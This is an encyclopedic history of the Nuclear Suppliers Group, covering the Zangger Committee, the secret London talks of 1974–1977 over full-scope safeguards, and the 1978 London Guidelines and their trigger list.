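# The Nuclear Suppliers Group and restraint on exports of sensitive nuclear technology

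## Nuclear trade and its rules before 1974

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of states that follow common guidelines when they export nuclear material, equipment and technology. Its members want to supply reactors and fuel to countries that need electricity or do research, without helping any of them build nuclear weapons. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, describes the group as the main way nuclear exporters coordinate their policies. It grew out of meetings that seven governments began holding in London in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device, and was first called the London Club. *Why was the NSG created?*, the group's own account, traces its origin to one clause of an older treaty, which exporters had already spent several years trying to put into practice.

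By 1974, suppliers had been trading for some twenty years and had an international inspectorate, a treaty and a draft list of goods to control. All three had gaps, which account for much of what the suppliers later argued about.

### Two routes to weapons material

A nuclear explosive needs material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, which in practice means either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, and making one of them is the hardest part of building a bomb.

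Enrichment is the uranium route to weapons material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and the rest is almost all uranium-238. Most power reactors need a few percent uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. Most of the effort of reaching 90 percent comes at the beginning. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 percent, which leaves 175 atoms, and then only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. An enrichment plant built for reactor fuel therefore causes concern, because with some rearrangement the same machines can continue enriching the uranium to weapons grade.

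Plutonium forms in a reactor when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. It stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste products, until it is extracted by reprocessing. Operators chop up the fuel by remote control behind heavy shielding, dissolve it in acid, and chemically separate out the plutonium and leftover uranium. Civil programmes wanted the plutonium as fuel for future reactors, but it can also be used to make bombs. Heavy-water production is also sensitive because a reactor that uses heavy water to slow its neutrons can run on natural uranium, which lets its owner make plutonium without an enrichment plant or a foreign fuel supplier.

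The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites from its headquarters in Vienna, puts numbers on the danger. In the 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which one cannot exclude that a state could make an explosive device. For plutonium the figure is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, meaning 20 percent uranium-235 or more, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in processing. People often take them for the minimum that a bomb requires, which is a mistake, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal components:

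| Starting material | Significant quantity | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium, such as the oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

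These estimates assume that the state already owns every plant it needs and has rehearsed the work with dummy material. If a country has only a power reactor, its fresh fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb, and it has no means of enriching it further. Its spent fuel contains plutonium, but it would have to build a reprocessing plant to extract it before the estimate of one to three months applied. If a supplier sells the country a reprocessing plant, that time falls to weeks, because the country will then store separated plutonium, even if the operators account for every gram. Inspection deters mainly through the risk of early discovery, and a few weeks' warning gives other governments little time to act on what the inspectors find.

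A reactor still poses a proliferation risk, because it produces the plutonium that can then be separated from its spent fuel. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, 2007) recounts that North Korea extracted plutonium from the spent fuel of a reactor it had acquired ostensibly for peaceful research.

### The first exports and the first inspections

The Americans who first drew up plans for controlling atomic energy had little faith in inspection. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) describes how the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan of the 1940s called for an international authority to manage nuclear energy. The planners rejected a system in which states kept their own plants and inspectors checked for diversion, because they thought it too weak. Governments later adopted much the same system. According to Ozga, they knew it was weaker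 but judged imperfect control better than none.

Nuclear trade preceded the rules that governed it. The United States kept its reactor technology secret until 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his Atoms for Peace speech to share the civil uses of nuclear energy. Washington then declassified a good deal of information, and exports gradually followed. One of the first major transfers was CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada supplied to India and that ran from 1960 to 2010. Accounts of the terms differ, but India was largely free to decide how to use the reactor's plutonium. Stewart writes that CIRUS had no safeguards, in part because the governments agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, describes the safeguards as minimal and adds that the agreement gave India wide scope to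 use the spent fuel.

The IAEA began work in 1957. Under its safeguards, a state records the nuclear material it holds, and inspectors check those records by counting, weighing and sampling the material. Seals and cameras monitor it between visits. In 1961 the agency adopted its first common standard for safeguards, and the United States adopted a policy of transferring to the IAEA the checks required by its own bilateral agreements.

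These early safeguards applied to particular supplied items. Under rules that the agency issued in 1965 as INFCIRC/66 (INFCIRC stands for information circular) and extended in 1966 and 1968, inspectors check only the items that an agreement specifies, typically a supplied reactor, its fuel, and the plutonium that forms in it. These are called project safeguards or, in the agency's current terms, item-specific safeguards. Under a later model, INFCIRC/153, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. These are called full-scope, or comprehensive, safeguards.

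A hypothetical country, Veltania, imports one reactor and then builds a second by itself, using its own uranium. Under project safeguards, inspectors follow the fuel through the imported reactor but have no right to enter the home-built one. Veltania can reprocess fuel from its own reactor and make a bomb without breaking its safeguards agreement, even if the engineers who designed that reactor trained on the imported one. INFCIRC/66 also lets Veltania, with the agency's consent, release some material from safeguards if it puts other material under inspection instead. Under full-scope safeguards, Veltania has no uninspected material to substitute. It must declare the material in both reactors and in any plant that handles their fuel, and diverting fuel from either reactor is a violation.

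Full-scope safeguards also had a weakness, because inspectors long concentrated on the sites a state had declared. They might have missed a third reactor hidden in the hills, but the state's legal duty still covered it, whereas project safeguards imposed no such duty. Few states are still in Veltania's first position. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA applied item-specific agreements in only India, Israel and Pakistan that year.

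### The Western Suppliers Group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Project safeguards also depended on the seller asking for them. This mattered less in the 1950s and 1960s. The United States then dominated nuclear exports, as Howlett writes in *EURATOM Nuclear Safeguards and the International Debate over Nuclear Export Controls*, and could set conditions that few buyers could avoid. By the 1970s France, West Germany and Japan were challenging US dominance, and a buyer who disliked one supplier's terms could buy from another.

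When India sought a power reactor, the United States organised a first meeting of nuclear exporters, which became the Western Suppliers Group. Its members had disagreed since the late 1950s about how intrusive inspections should be. Stewart credits the group with building a shared understanding of the risks in nuclear trade, but it produced no coordinated system of export controls. France in particular continued to insist on judging exports case by case.

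The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, although France and China did not join at first. All other parties must give up nuclear weapons and accept full-scope safeguards.

Article I of the treaty bars the nuclear-weapon states that have joined from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. It places no duty on a supplier without weapons of its own, such as West Germany, and it does not settle whether a nuclear-weapon state that sells a civil reprocessing plant is giving such help. Article IV, by contrast, affirms the inalienable right of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to the fullest possible exchange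 of equipment, materials and information. Developing states would later cite this commitment against the suppliers.

Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, parties may provide nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes only if the material is under safeguards. They may provide "equipment or material especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the more sensitive kinds of nuclear material only if that nuclear material is under safeguards (Zangger Committee, 2005).

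That sentence does not mention technology. A firm could therefore hand over the drawings for an enrichment plant and train the people who would build it without falling under Article III.2, as long as it shipped none of the special equipment. Exporters also took a narrow view of "the safeguards required by this article" when they sold to countries outside the treaty. They held that safeguards had to cover only the material they supplied and the material that passed through the equipment they supplied. The phrase could have been read more strictly, as requiring every customer to accept safeguards on everything, because Article III elsewhere requires this of members. Under the exporters' reading, a country outside the treaty could buy a reactor and open only that reactor to inspectors, whereas a member had to open its whole civil programme. This gave governments that wanted to keep open the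 option of building nuclear weapons a reason not to join.

### The Zangger Committee

Exporters had a more immediate difficulty with Article III.2, because the treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". If Canada decided that a component needed safeguards and Britain decided that it did not, a buyer reluctant to accept safeguards would order from Britain. Between 1971 and 1974, a group of 15 actual or potential suppliers met informally in Vienna to agree on what the phrase covered and on conditions of supply that would meet the treaty's obligations "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Some were parties to the treaty and others expected to join. The group came to be named after its chair, Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor.

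The members reached consensus in 1972 on two memoranda, one for nuclear material and one for equipment. These understandings were not legally binding, and each government would apply them through its own export rules. Three conditions governed sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. The buyer had to promise not to divert the material, or anything produced in the supplied facility, to nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". It had to accept IAEA safeguards on that material. It also could not re-export the goods to another such state unless that state accepted safeguards. They included the words about other explosive devices because India claimed the freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions.

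The equipment memorandum contained the trigger list, so called because exporting a listed item triggers the demand for safeguards. The text is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), usually cited as INFCIRC/209. The list covers reactors, except those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, and main reactor parts such as pressure vessels and control rods. It also covers heavy water and pure graphite above set amounts, plants for reprocessing and for making fuel, and equipment for enriching uranium.

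The list was short, and some members wanted to keep it short. According to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), an archive's summary of a British Foreign Office file, Britain worked to limit it to items that exporters could easily identify, and the committee left out casks for shipping spent fuel. Apart from whole reprocessing plants, the annex lists only two pieces of reprocessing equipment: machines for chopping spent fuel, and tanks shaped to dissolve it without setting off a chain reaction. Plants for producing heavy water were not on the list until December 1978. The list did not cover technology because the clause the committee was interpreting did not mention it.

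The conditions also left members to decide whether to sell at all. A member could export a complete reprocessing plant to a state outside the treaty, as long as the buyer made the required promise and let inspectors into that plant. Such terms might be enough for a reactor, but the product of a reprocessing plant can be turned into a weapon within weeks. Preventing that depended on inspectors raising the alarm in time and on other governments responding.

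The members also had not yet announced their rules. Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Norway, the Soviet Union and the United States sent the IAEA identical letters on 22 August 1974, and the agency published them on 3 September, more than three months after India's test. West Germany and the Netherlands wrote on the same day, but their letters omit the reference to obligations under Article III.2 because neither had ratified the treaty.

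France sent no letter, since it had refused to sign the NPT and took no part in the Zangger Committee, whose task was to interpret the treaty. The members did agree that when they sold nuclear material to a nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty, they would ask for assurances that it would not be re-exported without safeguards. This covered material passing through France, but not what French firms made themselves. France's absence therefore put the whole arrangement at risk in 1974. Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, later told the British that it might have been wiser to draft the committee's conclusions without tying them to the NPT, because the tie made them unacceptable to France. France eventually joined the committee, which now has 39 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

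The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) summarises a secret report of 25 March 1974 by an interagency committee in Washington. The report warned that other suppliers might not keep to the Zangger rules if they seriously feared that France would undercut them by selling listed items without safeguards. The officials hoped that higher-level diplomacy could persuade France to follow the committee's recommendations. They also proposed talks with the other suppliers of reprocessing and enrichment technology about new constraints on its sale. Those talks had not begun when India exploded its nuclear device on 18 May.

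## The secret London talks, 1974–1977

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water. India had not signed the NPT, and its promises to its suppliers did not clearly rule out an explosion it described as peaceful. The test showed that a state outside the treaty could build a nuclear device with imported help and leave its suppliers few legal grounds for complaint. A month later Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to the Canadian foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, as the National Security Archive recounts. Sharp asked him what to tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy, and Kissinger evidently had no answer.

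### Washington chooses a small meeting

An American interagency report of March 1974 proposing talks with other suppliers had reached the White House before the test. On 3 June, Kissinger (1974) told the heads of the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 255* (NSDM 255) that President Richard Nixon had approved the talks. The directive gave the negotiators four initial aims: guidelines for protecting weapons-usable material against theft, common principles for supplying enrichment technology, stricter terms or no sale where there were special hazards, and multinational plants for enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing. None of the four would have required a buyer to open its whole nuclear programme to inspectors, a requirement that became the main subject of dispute.

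Despite the directive, Under Secretary Joseph Sisco regretted at a State Department meeting on 21 June that non-proliferation had lost high-level support under Nixon. In July, Charles Van Doren and Jerome Kahan, a State Department planner, recommended a forum of nuclear exporters and identified France's lack of cooperation as the greatest potential obstacle to effective controls.

At a staff meeting on 2 August, Kissinger decided to go ahead. He accepted that the United States had a special responsibility as a sponsor of the NPT, but thought a new nuclear state would threaten many other countries before it threatened America. He was reluctant to see the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over a danger that ought to worry others more. He wanted to approach Moscow and Paris first.

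Later that month Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference with many states and a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial countries. He chose the quiet meeting, probably because a small group would be easier to manage and more likely to agree. Washington invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The buyer countries that would be subject to the rules had no part in writing them, and the French soon warned that this would cause resentment.

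In the autumn the Americans circulated a paper with five proposals, which they described as only indicative. Stewart sets them out from the US files:

1. Suppliers would cooperate with non-nuclear-weapon states only under agreements on peaceful use. The Americans meant this to exclude "peaceful" explosions as well as bombs.
2. They would supply nuclear goods only under IAEA safeguards, with rules on how long these lasted and how they covered material produced later. Plutonium from an imported reactor would then remain under inspection.
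3. They would show special restraint in supplying weapons-grade material and enrichment or reprocessing equipment and technology. The Americans had in mind multinational plants and safeguards on the buyer's whole programme. The mention of technology went beyond Article III.2 of the NPT.
4. They would require physical protection for materials and plants.
5. They might set stringent conditions on sensitive exports to countries or regions where such exports would add to the risk of conflict or instability.

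### Bringing in Moscow and Paris

The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it could become one, and it had co-sponsored the NPT. Kissinger's advisers assumed that Moscow should take part. They were less sure how it would react to being the only communist government among American allies, and considered describing the seven as the nucleus of a larger group that could later include Soviet allies. The State Department cabled its Moscow embassy about the project on 17 October 1974. By 21 December the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend. West Germany would attend if all the key suppliers did, including France, and Japan had not replied. American officials thought West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France.

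France had its own reasons to want controls. Kissinger's advisers reasoned that the spread of nuclear weapons would reduce France's standing as a nuclear power, and that new enrichment plants elsewhere would undercut its investment in its own plants. France also relied on the United States for highly enriched uranium. But French officials feared joining what would look like a cartel of nuclear "haves", and feared that the other participants at a conference would outvote them and then portray them as renegades.

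President Gerald Ford raised the matter with President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in Martinique in December 1974. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Giscard says that France would stay outside the NPT but follow its rules. He worried about a new controlling body like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies vetted exports to communist countries. Each member could veto another's sales, and one sale of electronics to Poland had taken three years to be approved. Kissinger answered that the suppliers would agree on safeguards, and each could then sell as many reactors as it liked without asking a central authority. He thus gave up, before the first meeting, any idea of a group that would approve or refuse particular sales.

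On 24 February 1975 the French had still not decided whether to attend the suppliers' conference. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of conversation, 'French Participation in the Nuclear Suppliers Conference'* (1975), they proposed first to present a paper, hear the American response and hold more bilateral talks. *Page 16 from FCO 66751* (2023), an archive's summary of a British briefing, describes their reaction to the American proposals. They accepted peaceful-use agreements and IAEA safeguards on what they sold, but opposed asking buyers for a general commitment to non-proliferation or for safeguards on the entire fuel cycle. They were open to encouraging multinational plants, and interested in placing safeguards on later plants that a buyer built from supplied designs. They were wary of special conditions for unstable regions, which they called "dangerous ground",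 presumably because suppliers would have to say which countries they considered unstable.

French officials said the talks would produce the lowest common denominator. George Vest, the State Department official who led much of the negotiation, agreed that this was in the nature of such talks. He and his colleagues wanted to proceed anyway, partly because they thought West Germany was about to sell nuclear technology to Brazil under loose safeguards.

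### The assurances of April 1975

Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, that he did not want any major supplier to be isolated. Sauvagnargues replied with conditions. On 9 April, George S. Vest of the Bureau of European Affairs advised in a memorandum that the United States could meet them (Vest, 1975), and on 18 April Kissinger gave the French ambassador the assurances. A State Department telegram (1975) lists these assurances: the suppliers would agree by consensus, their decisions would not be retroactive, and their meetings would be informal and confidential.

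The group worked by consensus, so any member could veto a proposal. France could therefore block full-scope safeguards on its own, without persuading a majority that they were a mistake. The members later required unanimity for changes to the guidelines as well, so a single member could also block attempts to strengthen a weak provision.

The bar on retroactive decisions protected contracts that France had already signed. The group did not deal with sensitive deals that predated the guidelines, including those with Pakistan and Brazil, so Washington had to take them up with each government separately. Even a sale that had not yet been signed could be allowed. The State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976) records that Sauvagnargues told Kissinger in March 1976 that the planned sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan was in keeping with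 the principles agreed in London.

Confidentiality made it easier for governments to compromise, but the firms that would have to follow the rules could not read them. Members recognised as early as 1975 that they would need to publish the rules somehow. Secrecy also let outsiders imagine something harsher than the group was discussing. It did not last, and in October 1975 the *Financial Times* described the state of the talks. According to *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023), British and American officials did not know who had leaked the information and feared they would lose French cooperation because of the article.

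### The first meetings

American memoranda written at the time date the group's first meeting to 23 April 1975, though the National Security Archive gives 25 April and some summaries give November. Washington's aims were modest. Sonnenfeldt, Lodal and Elliott (1975), in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, advised Kissinger that the delegation should compare national positions without seeking commitments, because pressing too hard on substance could threaten the enterprise. Kissinger was sceptical of some of the substance. When Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, named multilateral reprocessing as the ideal, Kissinger called it "pure ideology", according to minutes of the Verification Panel, an interagency committee that Kissinger chaired.

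*Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* reported that, despite this caution, the seven governments generally agreed that a buyer should promise not to use the goods to make an explosive device, accept IAEA safeguards on them, protect them, and pass them on only under the same conditions. The governments were also willing to consult one another about exports to tense regions.

The supplier governments differed considerably only over enrichment and reprocessing. France did not object to multinational ownership of such plants, but it would not make their sale depend on safeguards over the buyer's entire fuel cycle. West Germany broadly sided with France. The other governments, whatever they preferred, would not accept stricter conditions than France did, because no exporter wanted to lose a sale by being more careful than its competitors.

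The Americans redrafted their proposals to fit that limit. In a paper for the June meeting, the Verification Panel Working Group dropped safeguards on the buyer's whole programme (full-scope safeguards) as a condition of sale. It concentrated instead on requiring safeguards on any enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant that a buyer built using supplied technology. A buyer without full-scope safeguards would sign a three-way agreement with the supplier and the IAEA, and the supplier could then tell the agency which plants derived from its technology. The supplier's government would also help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant it sold. The group discussed these controls in London on 18 and 19 June. *Pages 13-18 from FCO 66754* (2023) describes the aim as common rules that would prevent unfair competition.

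### The dispute over full-scope safeguards

Canada reopened the question at the third meeting, in September 1975, proposing that suppliers sell only to states under "full-scope safeguards", a Canadian term that caught on. Under this rule, Veltania could not have imported its first reactor without also opening its home-built one to inspectors. The rule would also have ended the lighter inspection that buyers outside the NPT received. American officials expected treaty members to complain about this disparity, and acknowledged that equal treatment would mean requiring full-scope safeguards from non-members as a condition of supply.

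The French objected for the same reason. A supplier that demanded full-scope safeguards would impose the NPT's central inspection duty on states that, like France, had chosen not to join the treaty. French diplomats called the proposal "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" and alien to their philosophy. According to Stewart, they reminded the British that they had already tightened the safeguards on the reprocessing plant for Pakistan and were departing from Charles de Gaulle's doctrine of an independent French policy. They were willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier gained a commercial advantage, but would go no further.

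In August 1975 Britain explored a compromise based on "contamination", in which any facility that safeguarded material passed through would itself come under safeguards. If Veltania sent fuel from its imported reactor to a reprocessing plant it had built itself, that plant would become open to inspection. France argued that a narrower version, in which safeguards followed the material produced in exported facilities, would have the same practical effect as Canada's proposal. Neither scheme would have achieved this, because Veltania could deny inspectors access to its own reactor, uranium and reprocessing plant by keeping them entirely separate from the imported ones.

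British officials also had a tactical use for the scheme. In a letter of 15 August, quoted by Stewart, they predicted that the French would dislike contamination almost as much as full-scope safeguards once they understood its implications. The French might then settle for an intermediate rule that required full-scope safeguards only from buyers of sensitive equipment or technology. The British reckoned that four of the seven governments favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would accept them if France did.

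The United States had included the substance of full-scope safeguards in its own paper the year before, but it did not support Canada. In a memorandum on the September meeting, Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger that a tougher line could probably isolate France and West Germany but was unlikely to change their positions. American nuclear exports gave Washington little leverage over either country. Its special nuclear assistance to France was a possible source of leverage, but Ford had committed himself to Giscard on much of it. The French also wanted concessions on three matters of trade with the Soviet bloc, and Washington had promised them a sympathetic hearing when it persuaded them to attend. Above all, Washington had assured France that it would not be isolated. Breaking that assurance could have ended the talks and sacrificed the controls that all seven participants already accepted.

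The memorandum acknowledged a drawback to this choice. The expected agreement would permit West Germany's deal with Brazil and France's arrangements with South Korea and Pakistan, although the public had come to expect the suppliers to stop or severely limit such sales. Canada gave way, though its prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, was still interested in full-scope safeguards when he met Kissinger in Ottawa on 15 October. Trudeau complained of "crass business interests" that treated proliferation as insoluble and went on selling. Kissinger told him that an effort must be made, but the United States was not making one on full-scope safeguards.

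### What the suppliers settled in November 1975

The seven completed their text in early November. During the drafting, Japan and Canada wanted the rules to cover exports to all states, according to *Pages 44-47 from FCO 66758* (2023), but the guidelines applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Stewart attributes this limit to the interests of the nuclear-armed members. Britain, for example, both bought and sold nuclear goods, and one of its stated aims was to protect its status as a nuclear-weapon state.

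The talks produced a set of common policies that each government would carry out itself, without a treaty. Suppliers would require peaceful-use assurances, physical protection and IAEA safeguards for items on a trigger list, and would exercise restraint in selling sensitive technology. The British compromise on full-scope safeguards satisfied nobody, and France agreed only that the group could consider the matter later. The United States proposed making the supplier's involvement in enrichment and reprocessing plants compulsory, but this met strong opposition, so the text only encouraged it. France accepted the guidelines around 28 November and asked for confirmation that they would apply equally to buyers inside and outside the NPT.

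Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements and put France and West Germany on record as restricting access to sensitive technology. He added that they could not stop a country from developing such technology itself. Elliott and Lodal had already called an agreement on these lines a significant accomplishment, because a year earlier Washington had not known whether France would apply any safeguards at all. By that standard they were right, since France now accepted common conditions for its exports, which the Zangger Committee had never achieved. But France had joined the group without giving up the right to sell a reprocessing plant.

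### From seven members to fifteen

The members agreed in November 1975 to enlarge the group in two steps, beginning with current or potential suppliers that would probably accept its aims. Britain particularly wanted to include the Netherlands, its partner with West Germany in the enrichment company URENCO. The Americans agreed but worried that newcomers would reopen the text, and that the Dutch might insist on selling enrichment technology only to NPT members, a rule that France would reject. Australia had uranium to sell, but the members feared that inviting it would oblige them to also invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon. They discussed admitting developing countries that bought nuclear goods, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

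Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden joined in 1976. Switzerland was invited that June but waited to join until it had ratified the NPT. *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* records that it formally became the fifteenth member at the April 1977 meeting. A group of this size was hard to keep secret. The Soviet news agency TASS mentioned the "London Club" by name in 1976. *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* records that the British embassy in Moscow noted this as the first explicit mention in the Soviet press. In November the members agreed that they could make the group's existence and membership public, but not yet its work.

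During 1976 the United States also asked the members to support a moratorium on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, describing this as a "long term and stable regime of restraint". Most members, including France, were receptive. West Germany was uncomfortable, not least because of its contract with Brazil. Britain also preferred a softer approach, and its officials reported that they had persuaded Washington to refer to restraint rather than an outright moratorium in Ford's policy statement. A study group met on 7 and 8 October to discuss multinational fuel centres and international management of surplus plutonium. It concluded that the subject, including its economics, needed much more examination.

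### The second attempt at full-scope safeguards

After Canada gave up pressing for full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, Britain proposed the same condition. Most delegations agreed, and *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* names France as the only opponent. But the group met on 11 and 12 November 1976, just after Jimmy Carter had defeated Ford, and the American delegates could not make or accept proposals until the new administration took office.

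Carter's officials reversed Kissinger's approach and lobbied for full-scope safeguards. When the group met on 28 and 29 April 1977, Britain and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft, an unusual pairing during the Cold War. As before, most delegations supported it but France did not. For the third meeting in a row, the members failed to agree on changes to the guidelines. French officials worried about being isolated, as they had in 1975, and now talked of leaving the group or opposing further meetings, arguing that the group had achieved its objectives.

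The next meeting, on 20 and 21 September, could have broken up the group. In a telegram that Van Doren drafted beforehand, the State Department (1977) reported that France and West Germany both rejected full-scope safeguards and wanted to end the suppliers' effort. The Soviet Union planned to attack them for blocking progress and was threatening to walk out because it thought the group hopeless. Carter had raised the issue with the French prime minister, Raymond Barre, the week before. By then the Americans mainly wanted to preserve the group and leave the question of full-scope safeguards open for later.

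They achieved both. Nobody walked out, and the members amended the guidelines to provide for a further review of common safeguards requirements. The French refused a deadline because they did not want another meeting at which everyone criticised them, but they agreed that the group would meet again "as necessary" in 1978. The members also strengthened the provisions on support for safeguards and on responses to violations, though less than Washington had wanted. At Japan's request, they set up a working group on the overlapping controls that might result when several suppliers placed different conditions on the same goods.

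### Publication and the end of the meetings

In September 1977 the members also agreed to publish the guidelines through the IAEA. The State Department would have preferred to wait until the guidelines included full-scope safeguards, but it saw some merit in answering the charge that the suppliers were a secret cartel. According to the telegram, outsiders may have imagined the rules to be more restrictive than they were. Congress had criticised the secrecy, and the Dutch and Swedish governments disliked it. The members arranged to check one another's covering letters so that differences in wording would not suggest a breakdown in consensus. Fifteen governments sent the text to the IAEA, which published it in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254.

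No full meeting followed for more than thirteen years. The working group on overlapping controls met on 31 May and 1 June 1978, but France saw no need for the whole group to meet. French officials told the British that they would not block a meeting if members generally wanted one, but they doubted that it could achieve anything and expected it to revive the feeling among non-members that suppliers were ganging up on them. By late June the French opposed a meeting. Some officials also wanted to avoid one before the NPT review conference of 1980, where export controls were likely to be a sensitive subject. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union all favoured further meetings, according to Stewart.

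Washington might have pressed harder, but it had turned to another forum, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, through which Carter hoped to discourage reprocessing. Joseph Nye, the political scientist responsible for non-proliferation policy in Carter's State Department, had warned the British in September 1977 that enlarging the group and publishing its guidelines could help the French argue that its work was finished. He told Stewart in a 2015 interview that the evaluation had in effect postponed full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

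Nye's account, given almost forty years later, makes the pause sound more deliberate than the 1977 telegram does. The American delegation left London expecting to meet again in 1978, and had used the new working group to create a reason for another meeting. The telegram also shows that it was France and West Germany that wanted to postpone any review of full-scope safeguards until the evaluation had ended. The evaluation gave them a reason to wait, and gave the United States another forum for pursuing its aims after it had pushed France as far as it thought it could.

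## What the London Guidelines required

The London Guidelines consist of sixteen short paragraphs, a trigger list and a set of standards for guarding nuclear material. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) reproduces them along with the fifteen governments' letters, dated 11 January 1978. The suppliers signed no treaty, and these letters are their only formal commitment. In each one, a government tells the IAEA that it "has decided" to act in accordance with the attached principles when it considers nuclear exports, but promises nothing to the other fourteen governments or to buyers. The suppliers created no body to check whether members kept to the rules or to penalise those that did not.

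Most of the sixteen paragraphs use "should", and none uses "shall", the usual word for a treaty obligation. How strict a clause is depends on the words after "should". Under paragraph 4, suppliers should transfer listed items "only when covered by IAEA safeguards", a condition other governments can check. Under paragraph 7, they "should exercise restraint" over sensitive exports and "should encourage" buyers to accept shared control of a plant, but a supplier can claim to have done both and still sell the plant.

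### How the trigger list works

When a firm wants to export nuclear goods, its government compares them with the trigger list. A match does not forbid the sale, but the government should then approve it only if the buyer accepts the common conditions. Some entries, such as reprocessing plants, apply to every sale. Others apply only above a certain amount:

| Item | Amount at which the list applies |
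|---|---|
| Plutonium or enriched uranium | 50 "effective grams" to one country in 12 months (for plutonium, 50 grams) |
| Natural uranium | 500 kg to one country in 12 months |
| Depleted uranium, or thorium | 1,000 kg to one country in 12 months |
| Heavy water | More than 200 kg of deuterium atoms to one country in 12 months (about a tonne of heavy water) |
| Graphite with less than 5 parts per million of boron equivalent | More than 30 tonnes to one country in 12 months |
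| Zirconium tubes for reactors, with less than one part hafnium to 500 of zirconium | More than 500 kg a year |

The purity figures help officials tell nuclear goods from ordinary ones. Boron and hafnium absorb neutrons, so reactor builders need graphite and zirconium with very little of either, while most other industries have no reason to pay for such purity. The quantity limits allow small orders for laboratories. Each government presumably counts only its own exports, so a buyer could exceed the limit by splitting its orders among several supplier countries.

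For most equipment, the test is whether the maker "especially designed or prepared" it for nuclear use, a phrase the suppliers took from Article III.2 of the NPT. Enrichment plants, for example, process uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a gas that corrodes many metals. The list includes large compressors built to withstand that gas, but not general-purpose compressors, even if a capable engineer could adapt them. The suppliers did not control such dual-use items until 1992.

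An annex also covers plants sold in pieces. It defines a reactor as everything inside or attached directly to the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls the power level, and the parts that hold the main coolant. If a firm exports the whole set of major items in this definition, the same conditions apply as for a finished reactor. Each government may also apply the conditions to other single items in the definition.

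### Conditions for every listed item

A buyer's government must first give a formal assurance that "explicitly" excludes any use resulting in a nuclear explosive device, even one it calls peaceful.

The goods must also come under IAEA safeguards. Paragraph 4 refers to an agency document, GOV/1621, for how long these safeguards last and what they cover. The document appears to contain rules that the IAEA's board agreed in 1973, which the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) summarises. The board tied the length of a safeguards agreement to the period in which the buyer uses the supplied items. Even after the agreement ends, the buyer's duties continue for nuclear material it received or produced with those items, until the agency releases the material. A buyer therefore cannot wait for a contract to expire and then take the plutonium. Suppliers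 may make exceptions to the safeguards requirement, but only after consulting the rest of the group.

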